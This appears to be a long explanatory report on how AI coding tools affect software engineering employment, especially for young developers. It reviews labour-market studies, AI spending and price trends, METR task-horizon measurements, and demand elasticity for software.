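In June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was 4.3% lower than a year earlier, according to Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*. It was the 33rd month in a row with a year-on-year fall. In July the fall was 3%.

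### The figures for young software developers

The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and September 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) reported in the November version of their study. The number of older developers kept growing. The similarity between this fall in employment and the 19% above is a coincidence, because the 19% is a gap between two groups of occupations.

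A Stanford Digital Economy Lab dashboard, updated in October 2026, still shows a large decline in employment among the youngest developers since ChatGPT's release. Employment has fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown in the older ones.

For a while after ChatGPT appeared, the base pay of developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of older developers. Employers may still have wanted fewer young developers. If companies mainly stopped hiring lower-paid beginners, the average pay of the remaining young developers would rise even if nobody got a raise.

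### Could something other than AI explain the gap?

Critics responded immediately to the first version of the study. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others blamed overhiring at technology companies, remote work or the pandemic. To test some of these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, and adjusted for other differences between them.

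| What the researchers adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17 |
| How many job advertisements offer remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and degrees together | 8 |

Interest rates look like a poor explanation for the gap as a whole. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the researchers' February reply to critics, showed that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and doesn't distinguish young workers from old, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases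 affected beginners at software companies.

Remote work is a harder explanation to dismiss. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that AI exposure no longer predicted the fall in junior hiring once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with ADP's records, remote work no longer mattered much and the link with AI grew stronger. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data, and neither side has shown that its data are better for this purpose.

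To test for overhiring, the researchers left out technology companies, and separately all computer occupations. The gap barely changed. This is good evidence that something has happened to young workers outside technology, but it can't explain what happened to young programmers, because leaving out computer occupations removes them from the data. Overhiring therefore remains a plausible part of the explanation for programmers. Crane and Soto found that coders also fell behind their colleagues in industries such as banking, which counts against overhiring, but their finding covers coders of all ages.

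Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved from 18 points to 9 and was only weakly significant. Part of the gap may therefore have causes other than AI. Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, or demand for graduates may have weakened for other reasons. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect, so they treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

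The timing also casts doubt on AI as the explanation. Employment of young developers began to fall around the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was new and coding agents didn't exist. In their February reply, the researchers accepted much of this objection. In the within-company comparison, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they concluded that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall.

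Some of that earlier fall was a return to normal. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic compared with the others, and by November 2022 they were back at about their 2018–2019 position. The decline then continued for another three and a half years, so the end of the boom doesn't fully explain it.

The gap may also be smaller nationally than in ADP's data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 percentage points in a large government survey, compared with 13 in ADP's data. The two sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, where many programmers work, the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's data.

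A better test is to compare companies that use AI with companies that don't, but the results so far conflict. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found similar patterns by age, but these were unrelated to whether employers encouraged the use of AI. Danish employers may have reacted differently, or the American adopters may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors.

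### Fewer openings, and higher requirements

Job advertisements show that employers have looked for more experience since 2022. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) studied US advertisements for software developers. They counted jobs requiring three years of experience or less as junior and those requiring four or more as senior. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior advertisements fell by 14% to 15% compared with senior ones. The fall was smaller in other computing jobs, and there was none in mechanical engineering.

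The average experience employers ask for can rise because they advertise a larger share of senior jobs or because they want more experience for the same job. Suppose half of a company's advertisements are for software engineers with two years of experience and half are for lead engineers with six, so the average is four. If the share for lead engineers rises to three in four, the average rises to five, and a graduate with two years of experience sees fewer suitable jobs. The average also rises to five if the mix stays the same but the company now wants software engineers to have four years. The graduate then sees the same job titles but no longer qualifies.

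Westby and colleagues found that most of the increase came from employers asking for more experience under the same job titles. The remaining junior advertisements put more weight on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on specialised AI skills, so a beginner probably can't solve the problem just by taking a machine learning course.

The study is less convincing about the cause. The drop appeared almost as soon as ChatGPT was released, before most employers could have learned what it was good for. Technology companies were also laying off experienced engineers at the time, so employers could more easily demand experience. Earlier research cited in the paper shows that employers raise their requirements when jobs are scarce, with or without new technology. The comparison with other computing jobs helps, but the slump may have been worse at software companies than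 at other employers of computing staff.

In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas studied how young people enter exposed jobs, using a monthly government survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. Among people aged 20 to 24, the share working in the third of occupations most exposed to AI fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Young workers in those jobs were no more likely than before to become unemployed. The main change was that fewer people moved straight into such jobs from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate.

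Unemployment statistics can miss the problem because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. If a computer science graduate can't find programming work, takes a job in a café and then loses it, the survey counts them as an unemployed café worker, not an unemployed programmer.

The Dallas result supports the Stanford finding that hiring explains the decline, but it isn't specific to programmers. The three largest occupations in its most exposed group are shop supervisors, secretaries and customer service representatives. Atkinson and Yamco also warn that something linked to AI exposure, such as education, could be the real cause.

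### Why would AI hurt beginners most?

The usual explanation is that AI can do the tasks employers give to beginners. A new engineer at the clinic's software supplier might start with small fixes, such as correcting the format of a phone number. These are easy to describe and check, so they also suit an AI agent. A senior engineer spends more time deciding how the parts of the system should fit together and reviewing other people's work.

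Economists distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn by reading, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through experience. A graduate knows how to write a function that sends a text message. The senior engineer also knows which clinics complain when the wording changes, which nobody has written down. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at replacing the graduate's knowledge than the senior engineer's tacit knowledge.

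Wages partly fit this explanation. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis found that AI exposure was associated with slightly faster wage growth in occupations that pay much more for experience, and with slower growth in those that don't. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5% after the autumn of 2022, while average weekly wages rose by 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. But, as with young developers' pay, part of that rise may only reflect companies hiring fewer low-paid beginners.

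How people use AI seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand over whole tasks from those in which they mostly ask for explanations or work through problems with Claude. Employment of young workers weakened in the first group but showed no such pattern in the second. The link with handing over tasks was weaker for older workers. This is some of the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce these differences.

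### Do beginners or experts gain more from AI?

Beginners gained more than experts in the early Copilot trials, but a tool that makes each junior more productive can still reduce the number a company needs. Suppose the clinic's supplier has 30 small repairs a week and each junior can do 10, so it employs three. If AI lets each of them do 15, the supplier needs only two, unless faster repairs bring in more work.

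Later evidence suggests that beginners may not gain more from AI than experienced programmers. In *Who Is Using AI to Code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of about 160,000 developers on GitHub. Less experienced programmers used AI for about 37% of their code and experienced ones for about 27%. Overall, AI raised the number of commits by an estimated 3.6%, but nearly all of the gain went to experienced programmers.

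The randomised Copilot trials are more reliable than the *Science* study, but their finding about juniors comes mainly from Microsoft, where colleagues could correct a beginner's mistakes. The *Science* study covered far more programmers over a longer period, but those programmers chose when to use AI. Beginners may have used it for code they couldn't have written themselves, which wouldn't necessarily increase their commits. Both the trials and the study mostly predate agents.

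Agents probably favour experienced engineers more than autocomplete did, because senior engineers were already used to delegating tasks to junior colleagues and checking the results. At the company with the doubling target, senior engineers gained more than ordinary ones, though the difference could have been due to chance.

AI could reduce junior hiring whether it helps beginners or experts more. If beginners gain most, a company needs fewer of them for the same routine work. It may instead give that work to an expert with an agent if experts gain most. Knowing who gets faster therefore isn't enough to tell whether AI is to blame for the lack of entry-level jobs.

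### Who will train the next senior engineers?

Companies need senior engineers, who learn by working as junior ones, but each company can save money by letting other companies train them. AI makes this old problem worse because it reduces the value of the simple work that used to pay for much of a beginner's training.

Suppose a graduate costs the clinic's supplier $90,000 in the first year, including the time colleagues spend helping. If the graduate does repairs worth $70,000, the training costs the supplier $20,000, which it can earn back over the next few years. Now suppose an agent can do the same repairs for $5,000. The graduate's work then saves the supplier only $5,000, so the training costs $85,000. After two years, a competitor that trained nobody can offer the graduate a higher salary, and if the graduate leaves, the supplier loses its investment.

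If every company reasons this way, they will all save money for a few years and then compete for too few experienced engineers. Traditionally, graduates do simple tasks while they slowly gain experience. Davis expects companies to find this too expensive in the short run, but considers leaving graduates out unsustainable in the long run. A shortage would raise senior salaries and make training more attractive, but only after a delay, because new engineers need years to become senior. The shortage may never come if AI learns to do senior engineers' work.

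Hiring more graduates would solve only part of the problem. The experiment with the unfamiliar Python library suggests that juniors who hand all their work to agents may learn little from it, but giving them time to work through problems themselves makes training even more expensive.

Some companies are hiring more beginners anyway. IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said in February 2026 that the company planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers. IBM had rewritten the jobs so that junior developers would spend less time on routine coding and more time with customers. LaMoreaux argued that companies that stop hiring beginners will later have to recruit experienced people from competitors, at greater cost. The internet company Cloudflare set a goal of hiring 1,111 interns in 2026.

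These plans show that AI doesn't force companies to stop hiring beginners, but they aren't evidence that the industry as a whole is starting to hire more of them. IBM didn't say how many people it had hired before, so tripling the number could mean hundreds of jobs or thousands. Both companies also sell AI services and benefit when people believe that AI creates opportunities. An internship is much cheaper than a permanent job and easier to end.

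### Fewer students are choosing computer science

Young programmers are finding it harder to get hired partly because more of them are competing for jobs. The number of computer science degrees awarded each year in the United States roughly doubled in the decade to 2023. Students who enrolled during the hiring boom of 2021 graduated in 2025, when companies were hiring far fewer engineers. Many of them would have had trouble finding a job even without AI.

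Students have begun to turn away from computer science degrees. In a survey by the Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments in North America, 62% of responding departments said undergraduate enrolment had fallen in autumn 2025. At the University of California, the number of computer science students fell by 6% that year, after a 3% fall the year before. Some students may have moved to new degrees in AI or data science, which universities often count separately, so the number learning to program has probably fallen by less.

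Lower enrolment should eventually reduce competition for entry-level jobs, but it doesn't help people who are already looking. It could also worsen a later shortage, because students choose a subject years before they know what the job market will be like. Most of those who chose another subject in 2025 would have graduated in 2029, so their absence wouldn't affect the supply of engineers with five years of experience until about 2034.

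## Is this a lasting change or a short boom?

Programmers will probably keep using AI even if investors lose heavily on the companies that make it. In 2026 many firms spent more on AI coding tools than they could justify, and AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. But the tools have become so capable, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen so far, that programmers are unlikely to go back to writing most code by hand, even in a slump.

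Investment in AI companies, firms' spending on coding tools and programmers' use of those tools could each fall sharply without the others. The clinic's software supplier might halve its AI bill by switching to a cheaper model and still use AI as much as before. An AI company might go bankrupt because it borrowed too much, while its customers move to a competitor. Of the three, only a fall in use would show that the change in programmers' work was temporary.

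### Earlier predictions of the end of programming

People have been predicting the end of programming since about 1960. In 1960, a committee backed by the US Defense Department published COBOL, a language for business programs that reads a little like English. A payroll program might include the line "MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY", and some enthusiasts hoped that managers would read such programs or even write them. Few managers did, but COBOL was easier to learn than earlier languages, and it let companies run the same program on different makers' computers. As a result, companies wanted more programs and hired more people to write them.

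In his early 1980s book *Application Development Without Programmers*, the consultant James Martin concluded that office staff would have to create many of their own applications, because the number of computers was growing much faster than the number of people who could program them. They would use fourth-generation languages, in which the user describes the result and the computer works out the steps. To list the customers who owed more than $500, a COBOL programmer had to write instructions for opening a file, reading each record and comparing the amounts. In a fourth-generation language, the request might take two lines.

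Most of those products fell out of use. SQL, a language for searching databases that is often grouped with them, is still widely used, and spreadsheets gave office workers much of the independence Martin had predicted. Programmers lost some routine work on reports but had plenty of larger systems to build.

The number of software developers in the US has kept growing since the early 2000s, despite expectations that offshoring would make programmers scarce in rich countries. In 2002 the research firm Forrester predicted that 3.3 million US service jobs, many of them in computing, would move abroad by 2015. India built a huge software industry, and offshoring may be one reason the narrower and much smaller US category of "computer programmers" has halved since the early 2000s.

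These cases are a good reason to doubt predictions that programmers will soon disappear. Forecasters were often right that the technology would spread but wrong about how it would affect demand for programmers. Companies kept COBOL, SQL and their offshore teams for decades, so these cases give little support to the idea that AI coding is a fad.

The list is biased towards inventions that lasted. In the late 1980s companies also spent heavily on tools that generated programs from diagrams, and many later abandoned them.

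### Is the hard part deciding what software should do?

The best-known explanation of why such tools disappoint is Fred Brooks's 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued that the essential difficulty of software is working out exactly what a program should do and how its parts fit together. He called other difficulties, such as expressing this in a programming language, accidental. He predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

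Removing all the accidental difficulties would make programmers ten times as productive only if those difficulties took up at least nine tenths of the effort. Brooks thought they took up less than that, because earlier inventions, including languages like COBOL, had already removed so many of them.

An agent can write the reminder code for the clinic's booking system in minutes. But somebody has to decide whether a 16-year-old's reminder should go to the patient or to a parent, and a language like COBOL doesn't help with that decision.

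Unlike COBOL and SQL, which need an exact statement of what the user wants, an AI agent accepts a vague request and fills in the missing decisions. It therefore does some of the work that Brooks considered essential, though it may do it badly, for example by texting a parent about a confidential appointment. Brooks also recommended building rough versions early, because customers often don't know what they want until they see it. Agents make this much faster, so the clinic could try three kinds of reminder in an afternoon and keep one.

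Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, defends a modern version of Brooks's view. Ewerlöf argues that code is a by-product of coming to understand a problem, and that engineers can't hand that understanding over to AI and still take responsibility for the result. Ewerlöf accepts only three cases in which nobody needs to read the code: quick proofs of concept, software for personal use, and cyberattacks, where somebody else suffers if the code goes wrong. But Ewerlöf was an early user of AI coding tools and expects them to make the price of most software collapse.

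If Brooks is right, AI can raise output only so much while people still have to make the important decisions. But that is no reason to expect programmers to stop using AI, since a tool that only doubled their output would be well worth keeping.

### The race to use more AI, and the retreat

By early 2026 some companies were treating heavy AI use as a goal in itself, a habit that became known as "tokenmaxxing". Business Insider's series the "Great Coding Reset", summarised in The News International's *AI is reshaping software engineering, here's what developers say* (2026), reported that companies were encouraging staff to compete on leaderboards of AI use in early May but were trying to contain the cost by June.

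Executives at many companies shared the enthusiasm. The research firm AlphaSense found for Business Insider that companies mentioned tokens in 129 earnings calls in the second quarter of 2026, up from 57 in the first. One interviewee said in May that $10,000 worth of tokens could probably double the productivity of an employee earning $100,000.

Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that the average business in its data spent 13 times as much on tokens in January 2026 as a year earlier. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it benefits when rising AI bills alarm people, but the companies themselves confirm the trend. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in about four months. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the spending with more useful features for customers.

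Companies then began limiting AI use. According to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*, Uber now caps each employee at $1,500 a month per tool, and Walmart has capped the use of its in-house agent. Databricks, which sells data software, still gives its engineers an unlimited budget. In *The Pulse* (Orosz, 2026), engineering leaders at mid-sized and large companies also described trying to limit spending on agents.

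Returns were disappointing outside software teams too. The consultancy Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that AI was saving them far less than they had projected. Bain concluded, "The technology worked. The value didn't arrive" (quoted in Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble*, 2026). Most of those companies still planned to spend more.

The limits are also generous. Uber's cap is well above the $856 per developer that the company with the doubling target spent on Claude Code in April. If an engineer costs an employer $180,000 a year, spending $1,500 a month adds 10% to that cost, so it pays off only if the engineer's work becomes at least 10% more valuable. Chen and Stratton's data rule out a rise of more than 12% in the work that firms finished after adopting agents. If finished work is a fair guide to value, spending the full $1,500 on every engineer might barely pay for itself, while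 spending half as much could be a good investment.

The change in June was mostly an end to the competition to use more AI. *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (The Star, 2026) reports that Meta told employees it was still on track to spend billions on AI use in 2026, but wanted to find savings that wouldn't hurt its results. *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated* (Kobie, 2026) reports that token consumption at Amazon was still surging in October, months after the leaderboard closed.

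Anthropic's sales also kept growing after the cutbacks. Its revenue rose from $4.8 billion in the first quarter, as Quartz reported, to $17 billion in the third, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from uses other than coding, so some software teams may have cut back while other customers bought more.

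### What the fall in AI shares can show

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%. That left it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. According to Reuters, investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether that spending would earn enough, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

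Programmers could keep using AI even if these worries proved correct. A share price depends on the profits investors expect, and a useful product can earn its maker very little if competitors sell something similar for less. After the internet boom ended in 2000, the Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value and several telecoms companies went bankrupt, but people kept going online, often through cables those companies had laid.

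The comparison is imperfect because cables last for decades, while the chips that run AI models become outdated within years. If investors stopped paying for new chips, the AI industry would be left with less usable infrastructure than the internet was.

### How long a task can AI finish?

Developers' reluctance to work without AI, which spoiled METR's second experiment, is a sign that the habit will last. But employers pay for most of the tools and can take them away, so the tools must also be useful enough to justify their price. The Next Web contrasted the developers' reluctance with Uber's and Amazon's failure to show a return on their spending. The best evidence that the tools are becoming more useful is METR's measurements of how difficult a task they can complete.

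METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it should succeed half the time. The curve that METR fits to the results has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, H is the model's time horizon, and b measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 40 hours and b is 1, the model should complete 83% of eight-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. The hours measure difficulty, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

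In January 2026 the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, though the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

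By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would grow about a hundredfold in two years, from one week to roughly two years of work. If it doubled only twice a year, slightly faster than it did between 2019 and 2025, it would still reach about four months of work in that time.

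Two reanalyses suggest that the growth in time horizons is real but their exact lengths are doubtful. A LessWrong user varied METR's assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction (ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*). A 40-hour result could therefore be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

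The other reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked, but this can't explain the growth in 2026, which began at about five hours.

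A week of METR's tasks is also easier than a week of work at the clinic's supplier. The tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the results of most of them. The people who set the times were new to each task, so an engineer who already knew the code might have needed much less than a week. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

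The November assessment included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of the models, including the two strongest, met the standard it expects of employees (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). These results fit Brooks's distinction, as AI has become very good at producing precisely specified software but remains much weaker at deciding what is worth making.

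Even if models stopped improving now, they could still do many tasks that take a person a day. Further progress matters more for how much programmers' work will change than for whether the changes so far will last.

### Will the tools stay affordable?

Many companies got used to AI coding while investors were paying part of the bill. In TechCentral.ie's *Companies balk at soaring AI bills* (2026), Kevin Simback of the start-up incubator Delphi Labs called this the era of "subsidised intelligence". He warned that prices were rising as AI companies came under pressure to make money. The Pragmatic Engineer reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic had stopped subsidising its plans for large companies. GitHub began charging Copilot customers by usage.

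However, the price of any given level of ability has been falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

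None of the five tests involves software engineering, and an agent that works on a large program for hours may not get cheaper at the same rate. The price decline also slows over time. In the first quarter after a model reaches a new score, the price of achieving that score falls by 66%, but two years later it falls by only 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year.

The company with the doubling target spent $856 a month on each developer. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the same amount of AI work of the same quality would cost about $66 a month after a year. At the slower rate, it would cost about $182. If subsidies covered half the true cost and ended overnight, the price would double, but falling prices would make up for the increase in about three months at the faster rate, or five and a half at the slower one. Part of the measured fall may itself come from subsidies, though, and the fall could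 slow if AI companies had less money for research.

Bills have been rising anyway, because companies buy better models and use them for more work. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reports an economist's warning that cheaper tokens themselves contribute to higher spending. The same happens with many goods, as when lighting becomes so cheap that people stop turning off lamps. This is reassuring for a company in trouble, because it could cut much of its bill by using less AI, without going back to writing code by hand.

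Open-weight models provide another safeguard. Their makers publish the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and nobody can withdraw it later. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. That estimate is based on general tests, which may overstate what small models can do, since working through a large codebase for hours is harder than answering exam questions. Larger open models, which need more expensive hardware, are closer to the leading models.

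### What would happen if funding dried up?

The best models would probably improve more slowly, and the heaviest users would have to cut back, but most programmers would still have an agent. The export-control order of June 2026 was a small example of this. Developers who switched from Claude Fable 5 to an older model got their work merged at about the same rate.

A general funding crisis would affect every supplier at once, so customers might find it harder to switch. Much would depend on whether AI companies could cover their costs with what customers pay. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against revenue of $17 billion. After other costs, it made an operating loss of $567 million. A company in this position could spend less on training new models and keep selling its existing ones.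 But Fortune reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion in future years, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and commitments that large could bankrupt a company even if its products sell well.

If an AI company failed, its creditors would have good reason to keep selling access to its models. Programmers could also switch to open models. The clinic's supplier, for example, might rent a server for $5,000 a month and share an open model among its ten engineers, at $500 each. It would have to maintain the system itself, and the model would gradually become outdated as programming languages and libraries changed. That would be inconvenient, but the model would still be usable because an agent can read the documentation for a new library.

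Higher prices would end some uses of AI agents long before others. Suppose an engineer's time costs $75 an hour. If using an agent for a repair costs $20 and saves an hour, it is still worthwhile when the price triples to $60. If using one for a smaller job costs $5 and saves ten minutes, worth $12.50, it is no longer worthwhile at $15. Companies would probably stop running several agents on the same problem to see which did best, and would give simple jobs to small models. Engineers would make more of the small changes themselves, but most would still use agents for tasks that take all day.

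The outcome would be worse if companies had come to depend on more software than they could afford to maintain. If a company let agents write a program five times as large as necessary and kept too few engineers who understood it, maintenance would be expensive just as its budget shrank.

### What to watch until the end of 2028

Some of the most visible events will be poor evidence of whether the change will last. Shares can crash while the tools improve, and a recession can reduce hiring of programmers regardless of AI's effects. The observations in the table are more informative, although the thresholds are rough.

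| What to watch | The change looks lasting if | It looks more like a boom if |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use of agents at work | It stays near the 68% that JetBrains found in mid-2026, even after prices rise | It falls below half as companies pay the full cost |
| Finished work at firms with agents | Firms complete clearly more features than similar firms that use less AI | The gain is still too small to detect after two more years |
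| Programs that agents mostly wrote in 2026 | Teams still use agents to maintain and extend them | Teams rewrite them by hand or keep agents away from important systems |
| Open-weight coding models | They stay within about a year of the best models | They fall far behind, and those who depend on them give up on long tasks |

The best test may be whether programs written with AI in 2026 are still manageable after the developers responsible for them have moved to other work. A company might use agents every day and still regret what the agents built. If many companies start rewriting these programs by hand, that would be much stronger evidence of a short boom than another bad month for technology shares.

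Total spending on tokens will be especially easy to misread. If models keep getting cheaper, a company could cut its bill by 80% while its agents do the same work. The drop in spending would make it look as if the company were using AI less.

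## Will the world need fewer software engineers?

Nobody knows yet, because the answer depends on how much more software people will buy when it gets cheaper and how much of the work AI will leave to engineers. Cheaper software could create more jobs than it destroys if people still do a fair share of the work on every program, but if AI also decides what to build and checks the result, even a huge rise in demand might not save most of the jobs. The US government expects about 10% more software developers in 2035 than in 2025, while forecasters on one prediction website expect about 10% fewer.

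### How cheaper software can create jobs

Suppose AI halves the engineering hours the clinic's software supplier needs to build a booking system. If the supplier passes on the savings, the price halves too, and more clinics can afford one. Whether the supplier then needs more engineers depends on how many more systems it sells.

Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of demand, written ε (epsilon). It is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If productivity rises by a factor of A and the price falls to 1/A of what it was, customers buy A^ε times as much software. Each engineer produces A times as much, so the number of engineers changes by a factor of

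A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1).

If productivity doubles and ε is 0.5, sales rise by 41% and the number of engineers falls by 29%. If ε is 1.5, sales rise by 183% and the number of engineers rises by 41%. If ε is 1, the number of engineers stays the same.

| Rise in productivity | Change in engineers if ε = 0.5 | If ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | −6% | +6% |
| 50% | −18% | +22% |
| Twofold | −29% | +41% |
| Tenfold | −68% | +216% |

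Productivity here means finished software, not code. The 12% in the first row is the largest rise in finished work consistent with Chen and Stratton's data for firms that adopted agents. With either elasticity, that gain would change the number of engineers by only about 6%.

The formula assumes that engineers' pay is the only cost of making software, that companies pass on all their savings to customers, and that wages don't change. In practice, companies also have to pay for AI and may keep some of the savings as profit, so prices would fall less and demand would grow less. The formula also assumes that ε stays the same however cheap software becomes.

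### How strongly does demand respond?

The economist James Bessen thinks demand for software is elastic, meaning that when the price falls, the quantity demanded rises by a larger percentage. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), he divided US software output, adjusted for price changes, by the number of developers. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so companies needed more developers even though each one produced more.

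Bessen puts more weight on the longer record, because three years of data are only suggestive. Output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, thanks to tools such as automated testing and cloud computing, and the number of developers kept growing. Bessen finds it hard to see why a further 50% rise from AI would reduce that number.

But we can't tell from these figures how much of the growth in demand came from lower prices. Over the same years people bought smartphones, and shops and banks moved online, so companies would have wanted more software even if it hadn't become cheaper. Bessen doesn't specify which years the 9.3% covers. If it applies to 2022–2025, and falling prices caused all of the growth, ε would be about 1.5. If output would have grown by 4% a year anyway, ε would be only about 0.85, and higher productivity would reduce the number of jobs.

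If demand is elastic, the faster productivity growth after 2022 should have sped up hiring, but Crane and Soto found that growth in coding jobs slowed. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom could have hidden a positive effect on hiring, so the slowdown doesn't prove that demand is inelastic.

Elasticity can also fall over time, as it did for cloth. During the 19th century, machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make cloth, yet textile employment grew for decades because people bought so much more cloth. By the middle of the 20th century, people had most of the clothes they wanted, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. Bessen accepts that software jobs could fall in the same way if people stopped wanting new or better programs.

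Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is nowhere near its limit. They contrast it with farming, where machines eliminated most jobs because people can eat only so much. By their account, the amount of software has grown a millionfold, and a modern car contains about 100 million lines of code. However, much of that growth happened while computers were becoming far cheaper and more powerful, so it's a poor guide to what happens when only the cost of making software falls.

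Demand will probably grow more for some kinds of software than for others. New apps compete for people's limited time, which may be why the surge in app releases brought so little extra use. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that business software has more room to grow, because companies can keep automating work that people now do by hand. Business software also matters more for jobs, since only 10% of US software developers work for software publishers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Another 29% work in computer systems design, 11% in finance and insurance, and 8% in manufacturing.

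### Hiring at companies that bought Copilot

In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) measured the combined effect of these forces inside companies by following 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of US programmers. Early adopters of AI tend to be larger and were already hiring more, so the researchers couldn't simply compare them with other firms and used the dates of contract reviews instead.

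When Copilot went on sale to large companies in January 2023, all the firms were already paying GitHub to store and manage their code and had contract reviews scheduled. A large company's lawyers, security staff and buyers all have to approve a new tool, which is easier when they are already meeting for a review. Firms with earlier reviews therefore tended to buy Copilot sooner, for reasons that probably had nothing to do with their hiring plans.

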